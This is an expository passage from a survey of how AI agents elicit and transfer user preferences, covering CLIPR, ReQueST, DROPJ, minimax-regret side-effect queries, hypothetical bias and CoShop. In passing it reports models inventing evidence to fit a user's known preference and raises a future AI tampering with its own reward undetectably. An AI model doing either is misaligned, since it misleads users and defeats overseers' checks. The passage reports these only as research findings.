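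The paper's headline improvement of 36.3% comes from this same task and is measured against PPA. The improvement over LightGCN is about 10%, which is smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison with LightGCN also doesn't isolate the effect of transfer, because Multi-TAP, unlike LightGCN, has the written descriptions of what the shopper does in the *new* department.

### Writing preferences down as rules

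Language models make it possible to store preferences as ordinary sentences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that does this for household tasks. CLIPR starts with a few example requests and the possible responses to each, but is not told which responses the user prefers. A language model looks for ways the responses differ that she hasn't discussed yet, and asks her about them. When it judges that it has enough information, or has used up its questions, it writes a numbered list of rules. A model then reads these rules each time it chooses a response to a new request.

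In one of the paper's examples, the user says she always wants cold drinks and avoids caffeine after lunch. The system turns this into rules such as "Always serve drinks cold; never hot." When she asks for a drink at 3 pm, the options are hot coffee, iced tea and cola. The model picks iced tea, partly because it describes iced tea as a "non-caffeinated style" of drink. Iced tea usually contains caffeine, so the model can have the right rule and still misapply it.

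CLIPR also tracks how often the user accepts its choices. If its accuracy falls well below normal, it can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions made since the last revision.

Hyk and Saisubramanian first tested CLIPR with simulated users on three sets of tasks. It picked the preferred response 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 64%, 34% and 60% for GATE, which also asks questions but rereads the whole conversation instead of writing rules.

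They then tested the systems on 30 people aged 18 to 30. After up to five opening questions, they gave each system 14 kitchen tasks like the examples and 41 unfamiliar ones, which involved new objects, new social situations, or settings outside the kitchen. The third system, CIPHER, learns from corrections.

| Tasks | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
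| Unfamiliar | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

On tasks similar to the examples, CLIPR did significantly better than both CIPHER and GATE. On unfamiliar tasks, the paper reports a significant lead only over CIPHER. The two-point lead over GATE is too small to show that written rules carry over to new tasks better than the conversation they came from.

Every system did better on the unfamiliar tasks, probably because those tasks were easier. In a separate test with a simulated user, a model that knew nothing about the user's preferences chose correctly in 79% of the unfamiliar tasks and 55% of the others. Hyk and Saisubramanian designed the unfamiliar tasks to involve the same underlying preferences, such as preferring healthy options to indulgent ones. The study therefore tests whether a system can recognise a known preference in a new setting, not whether people who want healthy food at home also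 want it on holiday.

Rules are easy to read, but a rule such as "prefer healthier options" doesn't say how much taste the user would give up for health. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, combine sentences with numerical weights. For a collection of films, say, their method works like this:

1. It picks pairs of films, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons someone might have for choosing each film in a pair.
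3. The model condenses these reasons into a small number of named dimensions, such as emotional depth, action and humour.
4. It compares films on each dimension to give every film a score.
5. The method finds the direction in a standard numerical representation of the films' descriptions that best matches each set of scores.

The system then infers a weight for each dimension from the user's choices. *The Color Purple* and *Meet the Spartans* differ in thousands of ways, but if she picks the first, the system can show her its guess that she loves emotional depth. She can change this to "indifferent" if she chose the film for another reason.

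Wojtowicz and colleagues ran one experiment with 450 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and another with 449 people choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Compared with using the same number of random directions, using the named dimensions improved predictions of choices left out of the training data by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

Letting participants keep or remove each statement about their preferences raised accuracy on dilemmas by a further 4.5 points but didn't improve accuracy on films (the estimate was −0.7 points). Participants still clearly preferred the corrected profile of their taste in films to the uncorrected one, so agreement with a profile is weak evidence that it will predict someone's choices. The same caution applies to CLIPR, where 96.7% of participants said the rules were accurate.

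Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't study transfer between domains, and their dimensions would make it difficult. The weight someone gives to humour in films has no obvious use in a moral dilemma. An agent could perhaps find dimensions for both domains together by asking the language model for reasons that apply to either.

### How far do people's tastes carry over?

All these methods work best if the user wants similar things in both domains. Kang and Lee looked for such consistency in the prices people paid. They put shoppers into a low, medium or high price group within each product category, then checked how many stayed in the same group when they bought from another category. For some pairs within electronics, such as car electronics and GPS devices, only about 31% did. If the three groups are the same size, about 33% would stay by chance, so knowing a shopper's price group in one of these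 categories barely helps the agent predict their group in the other.

This result shows that a few purchases in one category can be a poor guide to another, but it doesn't prove that people's price habits change. Suppose every shopper has a stable habit of buying from her favourite third of the price range half the time and from each of the other thirds a quarter of the time. If a third of shoppers favour each range, and the agent sees one purchase per category, only 37.5% of shoppers will appear to be in the same group in both categories. Shoppers in one of the paper's datasets had about 25 recorded interactions each across all of electronics, so the number in any one category was often small.

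Another kind of preference is about how someone wants work done. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrected an AI assistant's analysis of a product because she wanted to know who used the product and how, not its market share. Six weeks later, she asked about another product without restating that preference. Yang and Liu collected 66 such pairs of tasks from two people's real conversations over three months. They tested three language models, and a fourth scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it reflected the earlier preference.

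| What the model received | Gain in preference score (95% interval) | Answers with fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the new task | | 5.8% |
| The whole earlier conversation as well | 0.204 (0.143 to 0.269) | 10.1% |
| A summary of the preference, with an instruction to apply it | 0.244 (0.177 to 0.313) | 10.4% |

The earlier conversation helped, and a summary of it was not reliably better than the full text. But both increased the share of answers that presented unsupported claims as evidence, by 4.3 percentage points for the full conversation (interval 1.0 to 7.8) and 4.5 for the summary (2.0 to 7.6). One of the three models, GPT-4o, didn't show this increase with the summary. In the flagged examples that the paper describes, the model made up the kind of detail that the user preferred. For instance, if the earlier conversation shows that someone wants to hear about a product's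 users, a model with no information about those users may invent some.

All three models scored lower when told to use the summary only where relevant than when told to always use it, even though the preference was relevant in every case. An agent that has to judge whether an old preference applies may therefore miss cases where it does.

The study provides little evidence of how often preferences carry over, because the two users had selected only pairs of tasks where they thought the earlier preference should apply. One of the users was an author of the paper. The intervals show how much results varied across these 66 cases, not across people in general.

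In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) assume that preferences depend on the problem as well as the person. In their example, Alice asks the same medical question in two situations. She wants technical terms when studying for an exam, because she has to learn them, but plain language when facing a medical emergency. An agent that remembered her preference for technical terms would give her the wrong kind of answer in the emergency.

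Li and colleagues built a test of this idea with simulated users whose preferences varied by problem. The models could ask up to five questions before answering. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task type (29.0%), the model's answers suited users less well after it tried to learn their preferences than when it gave a generic answer. The most successful combination closed only about 40% of the gap between the model's generic answer and its answer when it knew all the user's preferences.

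Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better. But forcing them to ask more made their answers in mathematics and science less suitable. Accuracy also fell, from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% after the models asked questions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The researchers gave the simulated users preferences that varied between problems, so the results show how hard such users are to serve but don't measure how common they are.

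### When to ask again in the new domain

Some preferences have reasons that apply almost everywhere. A user who avoids meat for ethical reasons will probably avoid it at home, in a restaurant and on a plane, and an agent that asks each time will soon annoy her. Other preferences depend on what she is doing. She may want a quiet flat because she has to sleep before work, but a lively hotel because she is going away with friends.

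People who disagree about whether preferences are stable may be describing the same behaviour at different levels. Alice's liking for technical terms changed, but she may have wanted the most useful explanation both times, and in that sense her preference was stable. However, an agent told to "give her the most useful explanation" has to work out what would be useful, and could easily get this wrong. "Use technical terms" is easier to follow but less likely to hold in the next situation. An agent should therefore learn the reason for a preference as well as the preference. If the user says she wants quiet because she has to sleep before work, the agent has some idea whether to look for a quiet hotel.

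If the agent doesn't know the reason for a preference, it can still calculate whether to ask. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the user values quiet over nearness in a flat, and it has to choose between a quiet hotel and one near the conference. As with the flats, the right one is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4. If her taste doesn't carry over to hotels, she is equally likely to prefer either.

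| Chance that her taste carries over | Chance that she prefers the quiet hotel | EVOI of asking which she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 1.65 |
| 0% | 50% | 3 |

If the burden of answering is 1, the agent should ask unless it is at least 74% sure that her taste carries over. An agent that assumes preferences are stable always uses the first row and never asks, while one that assumes they are tied to their context always uses the last row, so it asks every time and ignores what it already knows.

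The agent can estimate the chance that a preference carries over by looking at other people who have chosen both flats and hotels. This takes far less data than fitting a complete map between the two domains, and the estimate can differ between preferences. For example, people who need step-free access at home may nearly always need it in a hotel, while those who want a garden may rarely care whether the hotel has one. The agent could then carry over the first preference and ignore the second.

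When the agent does ask, it should probably have the user choose between two hotels instead of confirming a general statement such as "You prefer quiet places", because people in the film experiment liked their corrected profiles even when the corrections didn't improve predictions. If the agent can book both hotels, the question is also a decision query, so the agent can book the one she picks, provided she chooses without error.

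## Can an agent learn what is unsafe by asking instead of acting?

If the agent books the wrong hotel, the user has a few bad nights and the agent can learn from her complaint. Many programs learn this way, through *reinforcement learning*. They act, receive a reward or a penalty, and adjust. But a self-driving car that learned only this way would have to drive off a cliff to learn that doing so is unsafe.

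The agent could instead generate a video of a car going over the edge and ask the user what she thinks of it. She says it is unsafe, and no car is damaged. This lets the agent ask about an option that it should never carry out. To make the video, the agent has to predict the results of actions that it hasn't taken.

### ReQueST step by step

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. At the start, the agent doesn't know how its surroundings respond to its actions, what the user values or which states are unsafe. It then works as follows:

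1. It records behaviour in a training environment, without involving the user. From the recordings it learns a *generative model*, which produces plausible starting states, and a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
2. It uses these models to synthesise a trajectory that would be useful to ask about.
3. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral.
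4. It trains several neural networks to predict her labels, then returns to step 2 until she is satisfied with what it has learned.
5. It starts work. It simulates possible actions with the dynamics model and carries out those with the highest predicted reward.

Each label has a fixed reward. In one task, the reward was 1 for a good step, 0 for a neutral step and −10 for an unsafe step. If the networks gave a step an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward would be 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the agent would choose to do nothing instead.

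Ideally, the agent would ask about the trajectory with the highest EVOI. It can't compute this, because it doesn't know where it will eventually work. Reddy and colleagues therefore use four simpler objectives, and the agent makes a separate trajectory for each:

| Objective | What the user sees | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | What the agent believes is good behaviour | Whether it would pursue something worthless or harmful |
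| Low predicted reward | What the agent believes is dangerous | Whether it has the right idea of danger |
| High uncertainty | Steps on which its networks disagree | Where good behaviour ends and bad behaviour begins |
| Novelty | States unlike those she has labelled | Whether it has overlooked something |

In a test on a square map with a goal and a trap, the agent started with a few demonstrations that moved up and right to the goal. It wrongly inferred that going further in that direction would be even better, so when it first asked about places where it expected high reward, it asked about the far corner. The user labelled these places neutral, which corrected the mistake before the agent acted on it.

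### Realistic or informative trajectories

If the agent looks only for informative trajectories, it may produce a video that makes no sense. If it sticks to likely ones, it may never show her an accident. ReQueST balances the two by choosing the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\ln p(\tau)$$

where $J$ is one of the four objectives, $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned models, and $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts.

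The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. On the map, the agent needed $\lambda=0$ to ask about places it couldn't reach in one step. With images of handwritten digits, an intermediate value worked best. In the driving game Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by making every frame follow from the last according to the dynamics model. Without such constraints, the videos were hard to understand.

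### What the first experiments showed

On the map, ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines had the user label real trajectories from the training environment, produced by the agent's current policy in one and by random actions in the other. Neither baseline learned to recognise any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

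The task strongly favoured ReQueST. The agent trained in the corner opposite the trap but started the test in the corner nearest to it, so the baselines rarely saw the trap while learning. ReQueST could ask about any point on the map, and the researchers supplied the dynamics model instead of having the agent learn it. Asking about random points also worked, although it took more questions. The result therefore shows that asking about places the agent hasn't visited helps, but not that the agent can learn to simulate them.

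When the test started in the same place as training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse, so real trajectories were at least as useful as invented ones in that case.

Car Racing was a better test of the whole method, because the agent had to learn its dynamics model from images. ReQueST beat both baselines, mainly because the baselines' questions rarely showed the car leaving the road. Omitting the low-reward trajectories hurt ReQueST's performance most. But in all these experiments, programs with access to the right answers supplied the labels, so none tested whether people could judge the videos.

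### Tests with human feedback

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), contractors provided both the recordings and the feedback. The task was to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena, with instructions to avoid falling. The agent learned a dynamics model from these recordings and generated short videos from the agent's viewpoint. Contractors then spent ten hours drawing a curve for each video to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to its lowest value near the edge.

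The finished agent collected about two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random collected about one and fell in roughly half its attempts. Standard reinforcement learning collected all three, but only after more than 900 falls. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were by contractors making recordings.

In another version, the standard learner was rewarded according to the distance between two blocks, so it learned to push them apart instead of collecting apples. ReQueST could still do the task because its reward came from the contractors' curves.

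In the more recent *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), the user creates the imagined behaviour herself. She drives for about five minutes inside the learned simulator, called a *world model*, where she can crash on purpose. The agent then shows her pairs of clips from her driving, and she says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which she prefers.

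The method, DROPJ, gives more weight to answers about safety. If only one clip is safe, the agent trains on a target probability of 1 that the user prefers it. If both are safe, the target for the one she picks is 0.75. Under the logistic model with $\beta=1$, that target corresponds to a difference in reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. No finite difference gives a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gap in reward between safe and unsafe clips.

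The paper presents this as a theorem that the learned reward prioritizes safety. The proof shows only that answers about safety affect the reward model more than other answers do during training, which doesn't guarantee that the car will behave safely.

In Car Racing, ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each clip. Its best version needed 75 clips, so the user would have waited about four hours. Letting the user drive produced slightly better scores than ReQueST when both methods used the same kind of label, though the evidence was weak ($p=0.06$). It made no difference to how often the car left the road.

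DROPJ asks about safety as well as preferences. After 500 questions, which took about an hour, it left the road significantly less often than versions that asked only for preferences. But it scored fewer points than the best of them, because the car slowed down for bends. These results come from ten test drives per method and mostly from one person's answers, although the car performed about as well when trained on a second person's.

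### Where the examples of danger come from

The agent may still have to visit dangerous states to learn how to simulate them. ReQueST's first experiments used random exploration, which could cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues reply that one dynamics model can serve many later tasks, so the agent need not explore again for each one, and that it could learn from safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead of exploring randomly.

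Rahtz and colleagues tested whether safe recordings were enough to train a safe agent. They removed every recording that contained an accident, retrained the dynamics model and collected new feedback on its videos. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. It could learn to stay away from the edge without recordings of falls, because contractors gave low scores to videos in which it came too close.

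Asking instead of acting works only if there is a visible margin between safety and disaster. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor has no such margin, because it is safe until it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups instead, or hoping that it stays close enough to behaviour it has learned is good, though they acknowledge that the second won't always work.

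For DROPJ, Kazantzidis and colleagues included some deliberately unsafe driving in the recordings. They argue that real recordings could come from past failures or controlled tests, such as a vehicle gently hitting a foam barrier. That is reasonable when mild accidents resemble serious ones. But if a car skids at high speed in a way it never does at low speed, gentle tests may teach the agent the wrong dynamics.

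### When the imagined world is wrong

The agent uses the dynamics model both to make videos for the user and to plan its real actions, so errors in the model can harm both. In Rahtz and colleagues' videos, apples shimmered in and out of view, and long scenes sometimes became a jumble of colours. If the dangerous blocks weren't visible at the start, the model generated blocks in arbitrary places. The researchers therefore made the agent start where it could see the dangerous blocks, which isn't an option for a robot in a real home.

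Ideally, the user could check the finished agent by watching it in the learned simulator before it acted in the real world. Rahtz and colleagues say their models were not accurate enough for this. They also chose some settings based on how well the agent did in the "real" arena, which would defeat the purpose of learning safely if an accident there could hurt someone.

More feedback can make an agent's errors worse when it asks about options it cannot carry out. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which the agent imagines a seven-step route around a wall and a three-step route through it. If asked which is better for reaching the goal, the user may pick the three-step route. The agent would then learn to prefer a route that is physically impossible.

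One proposal is to ask the user which clip is more realistic and use her answer to correct the dynamics model. It uses the logistic response model, but replaces a clip's utility with the log probability that the dynamics model assigns to the clip's states given its actions. Training on her answers raises the probability the model assigns to events she finds realistic.

The agent learns very little from each answer. Starting from nothing, it needed about a million answers to learn the rules of simple puzzles, roughly what it would learn from observing 1,000 transitions. A program that knew the true rules provided these answers. Repairing an existing model is more practical. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% when the agent focused on places where it was uncertain, and to 93.2% when it chose places at random.

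The approach depends on people being able to see the errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim it at obvious errors, such as objects passing through walls, rather than subtle errors in physics. A user could probably tell that a car shouldn't drive through a barrier, but she might not notice that its imagined stopping distance on a wet road was five metres too short.

### When the user misjudges what she sees

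Contractors in the apple study had to draw a neutral score whenever a video was too blurred to follow. That was a sensible instruction for a monotonous job, but if the blur hid a danger, the agent could learn that the scene was harmless.

DROPJ lets the user skip unclear clips. When two people judged the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172. On pairs they both answered, they disagreed on only 2% of those that involved a possible safety violation, compared with 23% of the others. Kazantzidis and colleagues also changed some answers to see how much error the method could tolerate. It still worked well when 60% of the answers comparing two safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

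One proposal is to flag an answer for a second look when it differs from what several reward models predict. In a preliminary test, this caught obvious oversights. However, the agent needs a set of correct answers to start with, and the flagged answers may include those that would teach it about a new danger.

For some tasks, the user may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad, however carefully she looks. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of running a city's public transport and planning a long course of drug treatment. Rahtz and colleagues add that a future AI system might tamper with its own reward in ways that people can't recognise. Both papers point to research on using AI to help people evaluate behaviour, but neither tests this approach. Even when the user understands the video, she may judge a hypothetical accident differently from a real one.

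### Asking permission before changing anything

An agent that already knows what its actions do can ask the user which changes are acceptable, without showing them any imagined behaviour. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), consider a robot with a goal and a list of features of its surroundings, such as whether a carpet is clean or a door is shut. The robot may freely change some features and must never change others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it leaves them alone until the user gives permission.

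Asking about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones matter. It plans as if it could change anything it is unsure about and notes which of those features the plan would change. It then treats different combinations of these as forbidden, plans again, and adds any new features those plans would change. If no plan would move a particular box, the robot doesn't ask about it.

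Suppose the robot has to turn off a switch. Crossing the carpet is worth 10 to the user if she doesn't mind the dirt. Moving a box and opening a door is worth 8, opening the door and walking round the box is worth 5, and a long route that changes nothing is worth 0. The robot can ask about two features:

| The robot asks about | Worst case for that question | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | She would allow the box and the door, but not the carpet | 8 − 5 = 3 |
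| Carpet and box | She would allow the box and the door, but not the carpet | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| Box and door | She would allow only the carpet | 10 − 0 = 10 |

The robot asks about the carpet and the door. This is worst-case regret applied to questions: the loss is measured against the best other question the robot could have asked, not against the user's favourite option. If $u(Q,C)$ is the value of the best safe plan after asking about features $Q$ when the user would allow changes to $C$, the robot chooses the $Q$ that minimises

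$$\max_C\;\max_{Q'}\;\left[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found a question as good as the one found by exhaustive search, and it scaled much better as the number of features in the question grew. A simpler method that added features greedily did nearly as well for very short questions. The advantage was greatest when the robot could ask about four features and all ten mattered. When it could ask about most of them, the choice made little difference.

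The safety guarantee holds even if the robot asks poor questions. If it takes shortcuts when choosing a question, it may waste the user's time or miss a faster route, but it still changes only what she has allowed. In ReQueST, by contrast, poorly chosen questions can leave the agent unaware of a danger.

The guarantee assumes that the robot knows exactly what its actions change and that its list includes everything the user cares about. If the list includes the door but not the cat, the user may give the robot permission to open the door without considering that the cat could escape. Permission can also depend on other features. For example, she may not mind an open bedroom door while the front door is shut. Zhang and colleagues show that the robot can ask whether it may change something temporarily and restore it before finishing. That would prevent a door from staying open overnight, but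 the cat could still escape within seconds.

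## Do answers about hypothetical options show what people want?

A user who tells a robot that it may open a door is only imagining the open door, and she may feel differently when the cold air comes in. The same doubt applies to answers about invented holidays or flats that are already rented. Economists use the term *hypothetical bias* for the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. They have studied it for decades because governments and companies often need to value things that nobody can buy yet.

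### How large is the gap?

Researchers measure the bias by comparing stated choices with real ones. They might ask one group how much they would pay for a box of chocolates and let a second, similar group buy the chocolates with their own money. If the average is £12 in the first group and £8 in the second, the ratio of stated to actual payment is 1.5. Other experiments have the same people do both.

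Studies disagree about how much people overstate what they would pay. Economists long believed the factor was two or three, but in 2005 the pooled results of 28 studies gave a median ratio of stated to real amounts of 1.35. Among later estimates, *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* covers 159 comparisons from 50 papers and finds that stated amounts are 3.2 times real ones on average. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* uses 462 observations from 87 studies and finds a factor of two. For consumer goods alone, Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, find an average bias of 21%.

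A few very large ratios may explain part of the disagreement, since they raise a mean much more than a median. The kind of good probably matters too. Most people have bought headphones but have never paid for a cleaner river, so for the river they have no past purchase to check their answer against. Even among consumer goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt find a larger bias for expensive products and for speciality goods.

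They also find that indirect methods, which infer what people would pay from other answers such as choices between products, overstate it by more than asking for a figure directly. This is a problem for an agent that learns from choices, though the 28 earlier studies suggested the opposite. Haghani and Bliemer (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that the bias in choice experiments is often negligible in health, widespread and significant in transport and consumer behaviour, and mixed in environmental valuation.

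As with errors in value transfer, the bias does harm only when it is large enough to change the decision. The agent could correct for a bias of 21% by dividing every amount the user states by 1.21, but 21% is an average over many people and products, and this user's bias may be quite different.

### Making the answer matter

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, consider how a rational person would answer a survey question. If her answer can't affect anything she cares about, every answer is equally good for her, and economic theory can't predict which she will give. A question is *consequential* if she thinks her answer might influence something that matters to her, which gives her a reason to answer with the result in mind.

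In their theory, even a small chance of influence gives a person reason to answer truthfully. Suppose the flat a user prefers is worth 10 to her and the other is worth 4, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will act on her answer. Naming the flat she prefers is still better for her, but only by 0.06 on average, compared with 6 if the agent were certain to act on her answer. That difference may be too small for her to think hard about the choice. In eye-tracking experiments, people studied the options more carefully and became more sensitive to price as the chance that their choice would count went up.

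An agent has an advantage over a survey here because it can tell its user that it will use her answers. But she may then have a reason to lie. Suppose a user values both nearness and gardens, and the agent asks her to choose between P and R, the two flats that other tenants have taken. P is worth 12 to her and R is worth 10, so the honest answer is P. But if she says P, the agent recommends flat A, which is worth 4 to her, and if she says R, it recommends flat B, which is worth 10. A user who understood this would say R. She would get the better flat, but the agent would conclude that she doesn't care about gardens, which could hurt her later. If the agent asks "A or B?" instead, she has no reason to lie, since she gets the flat she names.

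Some methods reduce hypothetical bias without giving the answers real consequences. Researchers can warn people about the bias (economists call this "cheap talk"), have them swear an oath to answer honestly, remind them of their budget, or ask afterwards how certain they were. In a companion paper, Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) review 56 articles that tested such methods in choice experiments, and conclude that they reduce the bias overall, with some variation. Few researchers seem to worry about the problem. Only 2.7% of the papers on choice experiments mention hypothetical bias or external validity in their title, abstract or keywords. An agent could at least remind the user what she can afford, which takes almost no effort.

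### A real offer from answers about hypothetical products

Market researchers can make the questions in a conjoint analysis consequential by giving each participant one of the products she chose. Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, tried this in a restaurant. The answers predicted diners' actual choices better than answers to hypothetical questions did. But a manufacturer deciding what to build can't supply every product it asks about, as a restaurant can.

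Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, found a way to do this with only one real version of the product:

1. The participant chooses among hypothetical versions.
2. The researcher estimates her utility function from these choices and uses it to infer the most she would pay for the real version, which the questions need not have included.
3. The researcher draws a price at random.
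4. If the price is no higher than the inferred amount, she buys the real product at that price. Otherwise she can't buy it.

Suppose the real product is worth £150 to her. If she answers honestly and the estimate is accurate, she buys whenever the price is £150 or less. If she exaggerates and the estimate rises to £180, the only difference is that she must also buy at prices between £150 and £180, more than the product is worth to her. If she plays down her interest and the estimate falls to £120, she misses bargains at £130 or £140. Her answers don't set the price, so she can't use them to get a discount.

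Ding shows that telling the truth is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* of this game. Roughly, this means that nobody can expect to gain by answering differently, given what she believes and how she expects the others to play. He tested the mechanism with packages built around an iPod, and it predicted purchases substantially better than standard conjoint analysis.

This is about as close as economics comes to the problem of asking about some options and acting on others. But the incentive to answer honestly depends on the researcher's model. If the estimate for an honest participant could easily be £30 too high, she may have to overpay, so a cautious participant has reason to understate her interest.

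Later evidence also suggests that incentives help. They raise the accuracy of predictions by 12%, across 12,980 participants, according to OVGU's *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a summary by the university chair behind the 2025 analysis. Most studies check predictions against another choice made in the same session. Wlömert and Eggers used a harder test in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*. They questioned 2,679 music consumers before a new service launched, then found out five months later who had signed up. Predictions improved if the answers had real consequences, and also if the researchers followed each choice by asking whether the person would actually buy that option, a question any agent could ask.

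### Asking while the user can feel the difference

A user with every reason to be honest still may not know in January how much she would pay to have her bedroom one degree cooler in August. In *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, Perrault and Boutilier (2019) propose that the agent ask her while she is in the relevant conditions or soon afterward. They note that home buyers visit ten homes on average, and that 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside.

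Their agent controls heating and cooling while electricity prices vary. It asks the user how much money she would have to save to accept, say, a house one degree warmer for an hour. Her answer is an estimate of the difference in value between two states of the house, $x$ and $y$. The model assumes that the standard deviation of her error is

$$\sigma=c_1+c_2\left[d(x,y)+\min_i\,(1+\delta)^{t-i}\left(d(x,s_i)+d(y,s_i)\right)\right]$$

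where $d$ is the distance between two states, $s_i$ is the state she was in at hour $i$, and $t$ is the present hour. The minimum picks out her most useful experience, and the factor $(1+\delta)^{t-i}$ makes experiences fade with time. The burden of answering grows in much the same way.

Perrault and Boutilier set $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 0.05 and $\delta$ to 0.01. Suppose that temperature is the only feature, distances are in degrees, and the house is at 20°C. If the agent asks the user to compare 20°C with 21°C, the error is 0.05 + 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.15. If it asks her to compare 30°C with 31°C, the error is 0.05 + 0.05 × (1 + 21) = 1.15. The agent would need about 59 independent answers to the second question to match the precision of one answer to the first. If the house had been at 30°C the day before, the error for the second question would be only 0.16. After about 13 days, her memory of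 30°C would help her no more than the current conditions do.

As a result, the agent has to decide what to ask and how to run the house together. It might even be worth warming a room for an hour just to ask the user about it. Perrault and Boutilier prove that an agent that never asks can do arbitrarily worse than one that plans its actions and questions together.

They tested several strategies on simulated users over 1,000 hours of real weather from Austin, Texas. The rewards below are in dollars, after subtracting the burden of the questions. The last column discounts later rewards by 1% an hour.

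| Strategy | Total reward | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask when EVOI exceeds the burden | 892 | 64.6 |
| Ask every hour for the first 200 hours | 861 | 55.0 |
| Ask every hour throughout | 664 | 48.0 |
| Never ask, and leave the heating and cooling off | 514 | 57.3 |
| Know her preferences from the start | 1,248 | 124.6 |

When later rewards counted for less, asking every question at the start was worse than doing nothing. The agent that used EVOI spread about 180 questions over the six weeks, or about four a day, which is still a lot for a user to answer. In a second test, the weather switched from winter to summer and back. The EVOI agent asked more questions when summer began, but not when winter returned, because it had already learned what it needed about winter.

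These results show how an agent should behave if people answer better about recent experience. The formula for the errors is an assumption, and no real user answered a question. The assumption is reasonable, and some surveys use a similar idea by building their hypothetical options around a journey the person has made. But it would weaken much of the case for asking about unavailable options, because the stretched pairs of flats that an agent might invent to reduce noise under the logistic response model are the ones the user is least likely to have experienced.

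### When the user has no preference yet

A more basic objection is that the user may not have a preference to report. *Beyond expert users* gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, which is how far the treads stick out from the sole. She can't say what depth she wants. If the agent presses her, she may answer anyway, and her answer may depend on how it worded the question. She would then be constructing a preference as she answered.

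CoPref, the paper's model of such a user, divides features into three kinds, using a distinction from the economics of information. She can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She recognises what she likes in an *experience* feature only when she sees examples. For a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two kinds of fabric, she needs an explanation before she can state a preference. The same feature can be of different kinds for different people.

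To check this, the researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features. Everyone wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People then stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of the cases where they had asked for an explanation. However, the study counted any non-empty answer as a preference. People who have just read an explanation they asked for will probably feel obliged to write something, and their answer may not guide what they buy.

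CoShop, the paper's benchmark, tests how well language models serve users like this. Each simulated user has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly. At first, she knows only a few of the features that make it right for her. The model talks to her for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. It succeeds if she picks the target.

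Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had all the user's preferences in advance, but users picked the target only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with users who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref users. Its best result, 56% on clothes, was the highest of any model in any category. It had included the target among its five recommendations 65% of the time, so some users saw the right item and didn't recognise it.

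The five models typically asked six to ten questions and offered no explanations. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its average score rose from 36% to 46%, so the model could have taught users more by describing its examples fully. Stronger models released since then may do better.

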